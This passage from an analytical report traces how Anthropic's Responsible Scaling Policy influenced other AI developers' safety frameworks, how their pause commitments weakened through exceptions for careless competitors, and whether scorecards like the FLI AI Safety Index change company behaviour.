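The twelve frameworks also differ widely in content. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA concentrate on risks in particular uses of AI rather than only on catastrophes. Cohere's framework covers dangers such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory decisions. Anthropic wrote its policy for events that could kill thousands of people, so Cohere adopted the form but little of the original purpose.

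### Who deserves credit for the spread

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". It also says that some companies have since built filters like its own against bioweapons requests, and that the ideas behind its policy helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The timing fits the idea of a race better for OpenAI than for Google DeepMind. OpenAI published its safety framework three months after Anthropic, while Google DeepMind took eight months and published four days before the Seoul pledge. Meta took 17 months, which is why Adler considers the race slow.

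The UK government also gave OpenAI a reason to act by asking the leading developers to describe their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. OpenAI prepared an update for the summit and issued it 37 days after Anthropic's policy came out. According to *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, the update mentions the framework OpenAI was developing. OpenAI may have decided to write a framework because of Anthropic's policy or the British request, or it may have decided before either.

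Anthropic used the same request from the British government to promote its approach. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, part of its response, the company wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. It was therefore lobbying for the practice as well as setting an example, and developers that followed might have been responding to either.

METR, formerly ARC Evals, has a strong claim to part of the credit for safety frameworks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* points out that OpenAI's first framework closely resembles ARC Evals' outline in structure, though its vocabulary differs. That framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), recognises other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" and links those words to ARC Evals' page, not to Anthropic's policy. In 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written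 to meet Californian and European rules, still described its approach as drawing on the proposal "first introduced by METR".

Developers can credit a nonprofit more easily than a competitor, so these credits may understate Anthropic's influence. ARC Evals had a proposal, but Anthropic showed that a company could adopt it and keep releasing models. An executive at another developer would probably have found that example more persuasive than an outline on a nonprofit's website.

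The Seoul pledge best explains when the later frameworks appeared, since six companies published theirs in the month of the deadline. If companies had been imitating Anthropic one by one, their frameworks would probably have been spread over 2024 and 2025. But the pledge followed the model that METR and Anthropic had introduced, with danger thresholds, safeguards for each threshold, and a halt if the safeguards fall short. Anthropic may therefore have influenced Meta or Amazon through the governments that organised the summit, even if neither company was watching Anthropic.

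The clearest evidence of direct influence comes from a smaller practice, the writing of two internal reports. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced a Capability Report on how dangerous a model could be and a Safeguards Report on whether its protections are good enough. Six months later OpenAI introduced the same two kinds of report. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says in a footnote that this "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP" and links to Anthropic's policy. No law or summit had required these reports under these names, so norm-setting is by far the most likely explanation.

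According to the next footnote, OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangers to track "were informed in part by Meta's recent Frontier AI Framework", which was then two months old. Meta had been one of the slower companies to publish and scored well below OpenAI in the institute's index. Developers evidently read one another's frameworks and take useful ideas from them, including from companies with a weaker reputation for safety.

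### What the first pause commitments required

Anthropic's original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and required stronger protections at each level. It also made an unusually concrete promise to pause training or delay release whenever Anthropic could build more capable models faster than it could put the matching protections in place.

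It also specified that it would test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. A model that just avoided triggering a warning could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be short by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4).

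Anthropic promised that if a model failed a test before the protections were ready, it would stop training the model and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, the company would not resume training until it had defined the next safety level and met that level's security requirements. If the model was already past the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the model files and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

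OpenAI's December 2023 framework rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and model autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below. The framework described pausing as a "last resort" that might still be necessary. Google DeepMind's first framework was looser. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions.

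Commitments to pause, the most demanding part of Anthropic's policy, became common on paper. In September 2023, only Anthropic had such a commitment in a published framework. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, eight contain conditions for halting development, and six contain both. Only Cohere's contains neither.

The pause commitments might not have bound the companies that made them. Companies wrote their own thresholds, ran most of the tests themselves and could amend their frameworks. Anthropic made a serious public promise to pause, but its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance.

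### Exceptions for careless competitors

In 2023 Anthropic said it would not use a competitor's dangerous release to excuse its own. It would measure a model's risk against a world without other advanced AI systems, because doing otherwise could start a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

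Thirteen months later, Anthropic created a much wider exception. In a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. In the main text, Anthropic still promised to pause training if security was inadequate, although it expected temporary measures to make a pause unnecessary in most cases.

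Version 2.0 also made the pause less automatic. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it no longer thought the science of testing could justify such a precise figure. In March 2025 it abandoned another early promise, to define the tests for each new safety level before training models at the level below.

The other leading developers also published exceptions in 2025. In the second version of its framework, released in February, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what other developers did. Meta promised the same month to stop developing a model if the company could not reduce a critical risk. But it defined that risk by what its model would "uniquely enable", so a danger that competitors' products already posed might not count.

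OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, lets it adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must announce the adjustment publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove that it has. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The same version of its framework still requires OpenAI to halt further development of any model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

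| Date | Framework | Provisions on stopping and on competitors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Pause if safeguards are not ready; competitors' dangerous models are no excuse |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, test version | Limits on release and further development; no exception for competitors |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1 | Hold deployment or development, or take other precautions |
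| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Pause kept; safeguards may fall if another developer is careless |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | Adoption of safeguards may depend on other developers |
| February 2025 | Meta, first version | Stop development at critical risk; only risks that its model uniquely enables count |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Halt development at critical capability; safeguards may fall, under conditions |
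| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3 | May consider how much risk a model adds to that from competitors' models |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | No unilateral pause; delay only in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic was the first of these four companies to publish an exception that applies when competitors are careless, six months before OpenAI. OpenAI had certainly read Anthropic's policy by then, because it cites the reports that Anthropic introduced in the same version as the exception. It is plausible that OpenAI copied this weaker standard, but it did not credit Anthropic for the clause and attached stricter conditions to it. Both companies also faced the same new competitors, so they could have reached the same idea separately.

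These exceptions tie a careful company's standards to those of the least careful one. OpenAI's promise to remain "more protective" limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but a company can be more protective than a reckless rival and still be unsafe. Much therefore depends on OpenAI's other condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI makes that assessment itself, when it has a commercial reason to conclude that the condition is met.

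### Anthropic's third version

The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could greatly accelerate research, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody, including a state-backed team or the company's own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans are less demanding and include ambitious security research, complete records of its critical AI development work, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and outside review of its conclusions. Anthropic hopes to promote the industry recommendations through example and advocacy, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

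One of Anthropic's reasons is that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Another is that tests turned out to be less decisive than the company expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. A longer laboratory study gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

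Anthropic also says that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that one company might be unable to implement some future safeguards alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

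Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new approach avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

The image, from the story of Ulysses and the Sirens, also suggests an objection. Ulysses had himself tied up because he knew he would want to change course later. A promise to pause is most useful when it is hardest to keep, which is when competitors are close. If a company drops the promise for that reason, the promise protected the public only while it was easy to keep. Anthropic also gave up the commitment in anticipation of a situation it fears, a responsible developer pausing while careless ones race ahead, which it concedes "has not yet arisen".

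Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them now consider every developer's safety promises worthless. He also sees a problem for norm-setting, asking, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic had used its reputation to show that such a commitment was practical, so its withdrawal is unusually good evidence for anyone arguing that it is impractical.

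Anthropic's argument is still serious, because a pause by one of several closely matched developers might delay dangerous AI by only a few months and leave the others with more influence. Its original policy also had little detail on the levels where a pause was most likely to matter, because Anthropic had not yet defined them. The rewritten policy adds a new duty to publish a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, with review by outside experts in some circumstances. But these measures mostly help outsiders see a danger, while the old promise was meant to stop Anthropic from adding to it.

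### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the third version contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have such a model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
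| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' protections | Yes |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The policy does not require Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, a situation that the table leaves out and the company considers likely. The second commitment is easy to avoid because it applies only if every competitor meets the standard. If five competitors have such models and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

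In the third commitment, Anthropic promises to try to copy a competitor's better safeguard when the evidence is strong and the cost is comparable. If every developer adopted this clause and kept to it, good practices would spread even without a single leader. However, Anthropic itself decides whether those conditions are met, and it does not promise to delay a model while it catches up.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it "remain[s] free" to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if its policy does not require a pause. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification does not restore the commitment to pause. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July, still included the appendix on competitors.

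### Whether the retreat spread

In its July 2026 safety index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally. The index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But in its main recommendations, the institute mentioned pausing for only two of the companies, asking Anthropic to reverse the change in the third version of its safety framework and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding".

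OpenAI last revised its main framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so any weakening in that framework cannot have been copied from Anthropic's third version. OpenAI's framework also has a firmer rule on halting development than Anthropic's now does, although OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety.

Google DeepMind may also have moved before Anthropic. In February 2025 it was already presenting its safeguards as recommendations for the industry that it might not follow alone, an approach Anthropic adopted a year later. Anthropic did not necessarily take the idea from Google DeepMind, but its third version followed similar steps by others, so the dates do not fit an account in which Anthropic retreated first and everyone else copied it.

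Meta is a better candidate for downward copying. In December 2025 METR was still quoting Meta's promise to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk. Meta was among the four by the time the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. If METR's quotation was current, Meta weakened its promise during those six months, and Anthropic's rewrite came in the middle of that period. But the order of events is weak evidence on its own, because Meta was under the same commercial pressure as the others and had new leadership.

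Competition and politics could explain much of the retreat even if the companies did not imitate one another. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without government action. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause, but none of the companies had offered to slow or pause first. According to the institute, all of these statements were conditional on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under rules outsiders could verify.

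The companies therefore did converge on the position that each would pause if the others did. This position may be sincere, but it leaves out the commitment to act alone that made Anthropic's 2023 policy an example for others. GovAI feared that competitors would use the policy's third version as an excuse, and they still could, because few of them have revised their frameworks since it appeared.

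Companies that have weakened their pause commitments may still hold back some systems. The institute notes that by 2026 some systems had crossed thresholds that the companies considered too consequential for release without strong restrictions. Governments can also halt a model, whatever its developer has promised. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. But a government might not act until after release, whereas the original pause commitments were meant to apply during training.

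### A better grade and a weaker promise

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework has risen in every edition of the institute's index. Each grade needs to be read alongside the version of the policy in force at the time.

| Edition | Version in force | Unilateral pause? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.0 | Yes, with an exception for careless competitors | D+ |
| July 2025 | 2.2 | Yes, with the same kind of exception | C |
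| December 2025 | 2.2 | Yes, with the same kind of exception | C+ |
| July 2026 | 3.3 when the institute stopped gathering evidence | No | B- |

Most of the rise in Anthropic's score has little to do with the text of its policy. Anthropic made only limited changes between versions 2.0 and 2.2, and some loosened the policy. In May 2025, for instance, it decided that its security standard at the time need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Between July and December 2025 it did not change the policy, yet its score rose from 2.15 to 2.65. Changes in the index's indicators and reviewers may explain part of the rise. Reviewers may also have given Anthropic credit for carrying out its policy, since it activated stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025.

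The last step, from C+ to B-, may have been tiny, but reviewers did not lower the grade when Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment. This is partly because the domain's four indicators cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs its decisions, and none is specifically about pausing. The third version of the framework also gave reviewers more to credit under several indicators, including regular risk reports and a larger role for outside reviewers. The institute praised Anthropic for a comparatively detailed framework with commitments to third-party audits.

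An average score lets additions to a framework make up for a lost pause commitment, as could happen in SaferAI's ratings too. A danger threshold matters mainly if crossing it changes what the company does, so a pause commitment is better understood as something the other features depend on than as one good feature among many. Someone who takes this view would multiply the quality of a framework's rules by the chance that the company follows them under pressure. If, for example, the quality rises from 60 to 70 out of 100 while the chance falls from 50% to 35%, the product falls from 30 to 24.5, even though a reader of the document would see an improvement.

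Nobody can measure that second number well, which is a good reason for scorecards not to multiply by a guess at it. A simpler remedy would be to report the pause commitment separately, with the date and wording of every change. The institute did part of this in its July 2026 edition by criticising the retreat in the main findings. But anyone who looked only at the framework grades would have concluded that Anthropic and Meta had improved, OpenAI had stayed the same and Google DeepMind had fallen from a C+ to a C.

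## Whether being rated changes what companies do

Poor grades may embarrass companies into improving their safety practices, so scores could rise from one edition of a scorecard to the next even if no company followed a leader and no law changed. Researchers have looked for this effect in pollution, charitable giving and legal education. Ratings often changed what organisations did, but not always for the better, and the effect depended heavily on who else cared about the grade.

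### Evidence from other ratings

Much of the evidence concerns KLD Research & Analytics, a firm that rated companies' social and environmental records for investors. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies around the time KLD expanded its coverage. They expected poorly rated companies to respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply or had the most to gain. Newly rated companies with poor ratings did cut their toxic emissions more than unrated or better-rated companies.

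*Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) examines whether ratings also affect a company through its competitors. The rating firm KLD began rating the 1,000 largest listed American companies in 2001 and the next 2,000 in 2003. KLD chose companies by size, so a company that was already cutting its emissions could not opt in. The study followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 and measured how each company's emissions changed as KLD rated more of its competitors.

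On average, each extra percentage point of competitors with a rating went with 6.6% lower emissions, but the response varied:

- Companies with good, mixed or neutral ratings cut emissions in every setting.
- Companies with poor ratings did so only in highly competitive or heavily regulated industries.
- Unrated companies did so only in heavily regulated industries.

The 6.6% figure looks too large to take literally, because it implies that ten extra points would cut emissions by about half. The researchers also had to assume that the general trend in emissions was linear. Because KLD's expansions fell in particular years, the researchers could not separate the effect of the ratings from that of other events in those years. They acknowledge that without random assignment they cannot prove that the ratings caused the reductions.

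High ratings can also lead companies to do less of what earned them the rating. BYU Marriott (2022) describes a study of 379 companies in the 1990s, which cut charitable giving by about 25% immediately after KLD rated them highly for philanthropy. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) suggests that managers worried about looking careless with shareholders' money and disliked the extra scrutiny. It argues that regression to the mean does not explain the drop, because the generous companies had given more than others for many years before the rating existed.

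The AI Safety Index does not show the companies with the lowest grades gaining most, as they should have if AI companies responded as the polluters did. In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported the index's results under a headline that singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. By the next edition, Meta's score had risen, but DeepSeek's and xAI's had fallen sharply.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) praised Anthropic's human uplift trial and privacy policy, but the company soon dropped both. It may have done so for commercial reasons, but the praise was not enough to make it keep them.

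### Better grades without better conduct

Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. As Sharkey and Bromley recount, the schools first denounced the rankings. But prospective students and employers found them useful, so the schools began doing things that would raise their rank, even where the benefit to students was less clear.

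A rating can change behaviour without improving what it is meant to measure. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its conduct, and they expect it most where monitoring is weak. American polluters report their own emissions, but the law requires them to do so, and regulators inspect sites and fine companies for false figures.

Sharkey and Bromley tested for false reporting by comparing companies in states with many inspections and states with few. If companies were faking their reductions, the reported reductions should have been smaller where inspectors were more likely to catch them. The researchers found no such difference. The test is rough because it uses inspection rates from 2009 and the state where a company has its headquarters rather than the states where it has plants.

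FLI's index has much weaker checks, because it takes companies' official statements on trust. Good marks may also be less informative than bad ones. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) found that companies with more environmental "concerns" in KLD's ratings went on to pollute slightly more and break more rules, while "strengths" did not predict either outcome. If AI scorecards behave similarly, an F for having no safety framework is more informative than a B- for having a detailed one.

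### Whistleblowing policies

Employees may be the first to notice that a model is dangerous or that managers are ignoring a risk. A public whistleblowing policy lets outsiders check how staff can report such concerns and whether the company promises not to retaliate. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. The institute told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to "match OpenAI's transparency standard".

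| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy public | Full policy public, updated in January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Parts public | Policy public, updated in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Parts public, in its parent company's code of conduct | Still no public policy |
| Meta | Parts public | Main policy still not public; procedure for AI risks in development |
| xAI | Details given in FLI's survey | Still no public policy |

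FLI's index cannot have prompted OpenAI to publish its policy, because the company did so in 2024, before the index's first edition. OpenAI is also a poor example of a careful developer raising standards voluntarily, because it acted only after journalists revealed that it had bound staff to highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which forbade them to criticise the company.

Anthropic had several reasons to publish its whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked it to, and OpenAI had shown that a developer could do so by publishing its own. Anthropic's safety framework already included commitments on reporting breaches, and California had enacted SB 53 in September 2025. By December, according to FLI, Anthropic had shared more details of its policy and promised a public version soon. The order of events fits all of these explanations.

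SB 53 better explains why companies have reporting systems than why they publish their policies on them. According to the Future of Life Institute, the law protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and requires developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates. None of the provisions the institute lists requires a company to post its policy online.

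Meta's wording suggests that SB 53 influenced it more than OpenAI's example did. Meta told FLI that its new procedure would cover any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, and SB 53 uses the same phrase. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI faced much the same pressures as Anthropic, but a year after FLI's request none of them had published its main policy.

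Publishing a policy can also raise a company's score without giving employees any more protection. In July 2025 FLI judged the quality of each company's policy on 29 points, using public documents and survey answers, and gave zero wherever it found no information. A company with a good private policy could therefore score higher just by posting it. A year later, reviewers thought that Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

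Figures on how a whistleblowing system works in practice would be harder to produce for show. To reach FLI's highest tier of transparency, a company must disclose how many reports it receives, what they concern and what it does about them. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish annual whistleblowing statistics.

### Answering the survey

FLI's own survey is a cleaner test, because no law requires companies to complete it and they would have no reason to if the index did not exist.

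| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Participation in the fixed group rose from two companies to five, which is good evidence that large developers care enough about the index to cooperate with it. Anthropic answered later than OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai, so the pattern doesn't suggest that the other developers were following it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic may have followed OpenAI, or each may have decided that not answering was lowering its score.

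xAI shows that cooperation can also end. SpaceX acquired the company in February 2026, and FLI sent out its survey that April. New owners may have had other priorities, or xAI may have seen little benefit in continuing after three low grades. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have never answered.

Completing a survey can make a company's practices easier to check, though it does not make a model safer. Google DeepMind and Meta both used the survey to describe whistleblowing arrangements that outsiders could not otherwise see. The answers may also commit a company to future changes, as when Meta described a reporting procedure it had not yet finished.

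### Who has to care about a grade

Sharkey and Bromley conclude that ratings change what companies do mainly when a company expects customers, competitors or regulators to react to the ratings. Socially responsible investors used KLD's ratings to choose shares, and KLD built a stock index from them. Law schools likewise depended on applicants who read the rankings.

The most visible audience for AI safety scores is the press. Kulp joked in Fortune about the companies' poor grades in the December 2025 report card. Axios treated the July 2026 edition as a sign that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Such coverage can embarrass a company and give lawmakers an argument for regulation, but a bad headline does much less harm than losing investors or customers. A company's legal duties under SB 53 don't depend on its grade.

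Companies can also dispute the standard, as Mistral did over the index's treatment of downloadable models. The law schools objected at first too, so Mistral's complaint does not mean it will always ignore the index. The schools gave in because their applicants cared about the rankings, and Mistral would probably need similar pressure from its customers to do the same.

### Tests for a rating effect

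FLI publishes recommendations for each company, so readers can check how often companies follow them. It presented the July 2025 recommendations as ways to raise future scores with "relatively modest effort".

| Request | Companies asked | Done by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the survey (December 2025) | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Meta |
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy (July 2025) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic |
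| Publish a safety framework (July 2025) | DeepSeek, Z.ai | Neither |
| Publish a concrete plan for controlling human-level AI (July 2025) | All seven companies then in the index | None, in the reviewers' judgement |

Companies carried out two of these 16 requests, both among the easier ones. This fits Chatterji and Toffel's expectation that companies respond where improvement is inexpensive. But companies might have made these changes without being asked, so the number of completed requests alone doesn't show that the requests had any effect.

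A better test compares requested changes with similar changes that nobody requested. For the survey, this comparison does not support the idea that public recommendations matter. Four companies had not answered by July 2025, and FLI's recommendations that month did not mention the survey. Two of the four, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, answered the next survey anyway. In December, FLI did recommend answering the survey, and one company in three complied. However, every company had received the survey, so this comparison tests only the added effect of a public recommendation.

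The whistleblowing case is no more decisive. In July 2025, six companies had not published a full whistleblowing policy, and FLI asked four of them to do so. If one of the six was going to publish one anyway, there was a two-in-three chance that it would be one of those four.

A scorecard can also spread a leading company's practice. When FLI told four companies to match OpenAI, it drew their attention to OpenAI's policy and gave them a reason to copy it. To separate the effects of the request and the example, researchers could sort possible changes by whether FLI requested them and whether a leading company had already made them. Suppose companies adopt 10% of changes with neither a request nor an example, 20% with only a request, 25% with only an example and 60% with both. The request alone would then add 10 percentage points and the example alone 15. Together they would add 50, more than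 the 25 expected if their effects simply added up, which would mean that they reinforce each other.

FLI could run a stronger test by listing ten comparable improvements for each of its nine companies, publishing five chosen at random, and sealing the rest until the next edition. That would give 45 requested changes and 45 unrequested ones. If companies made 35% of the requested changes and 10% of the others, the difference would be about three times its standard error, which would be strong evidence of an effect. A difference of 20% against 10% would be only 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Decisions within one company are also related, so the real uncertainty would be larger. FLI would have to withhold some useful advice for six months or more.
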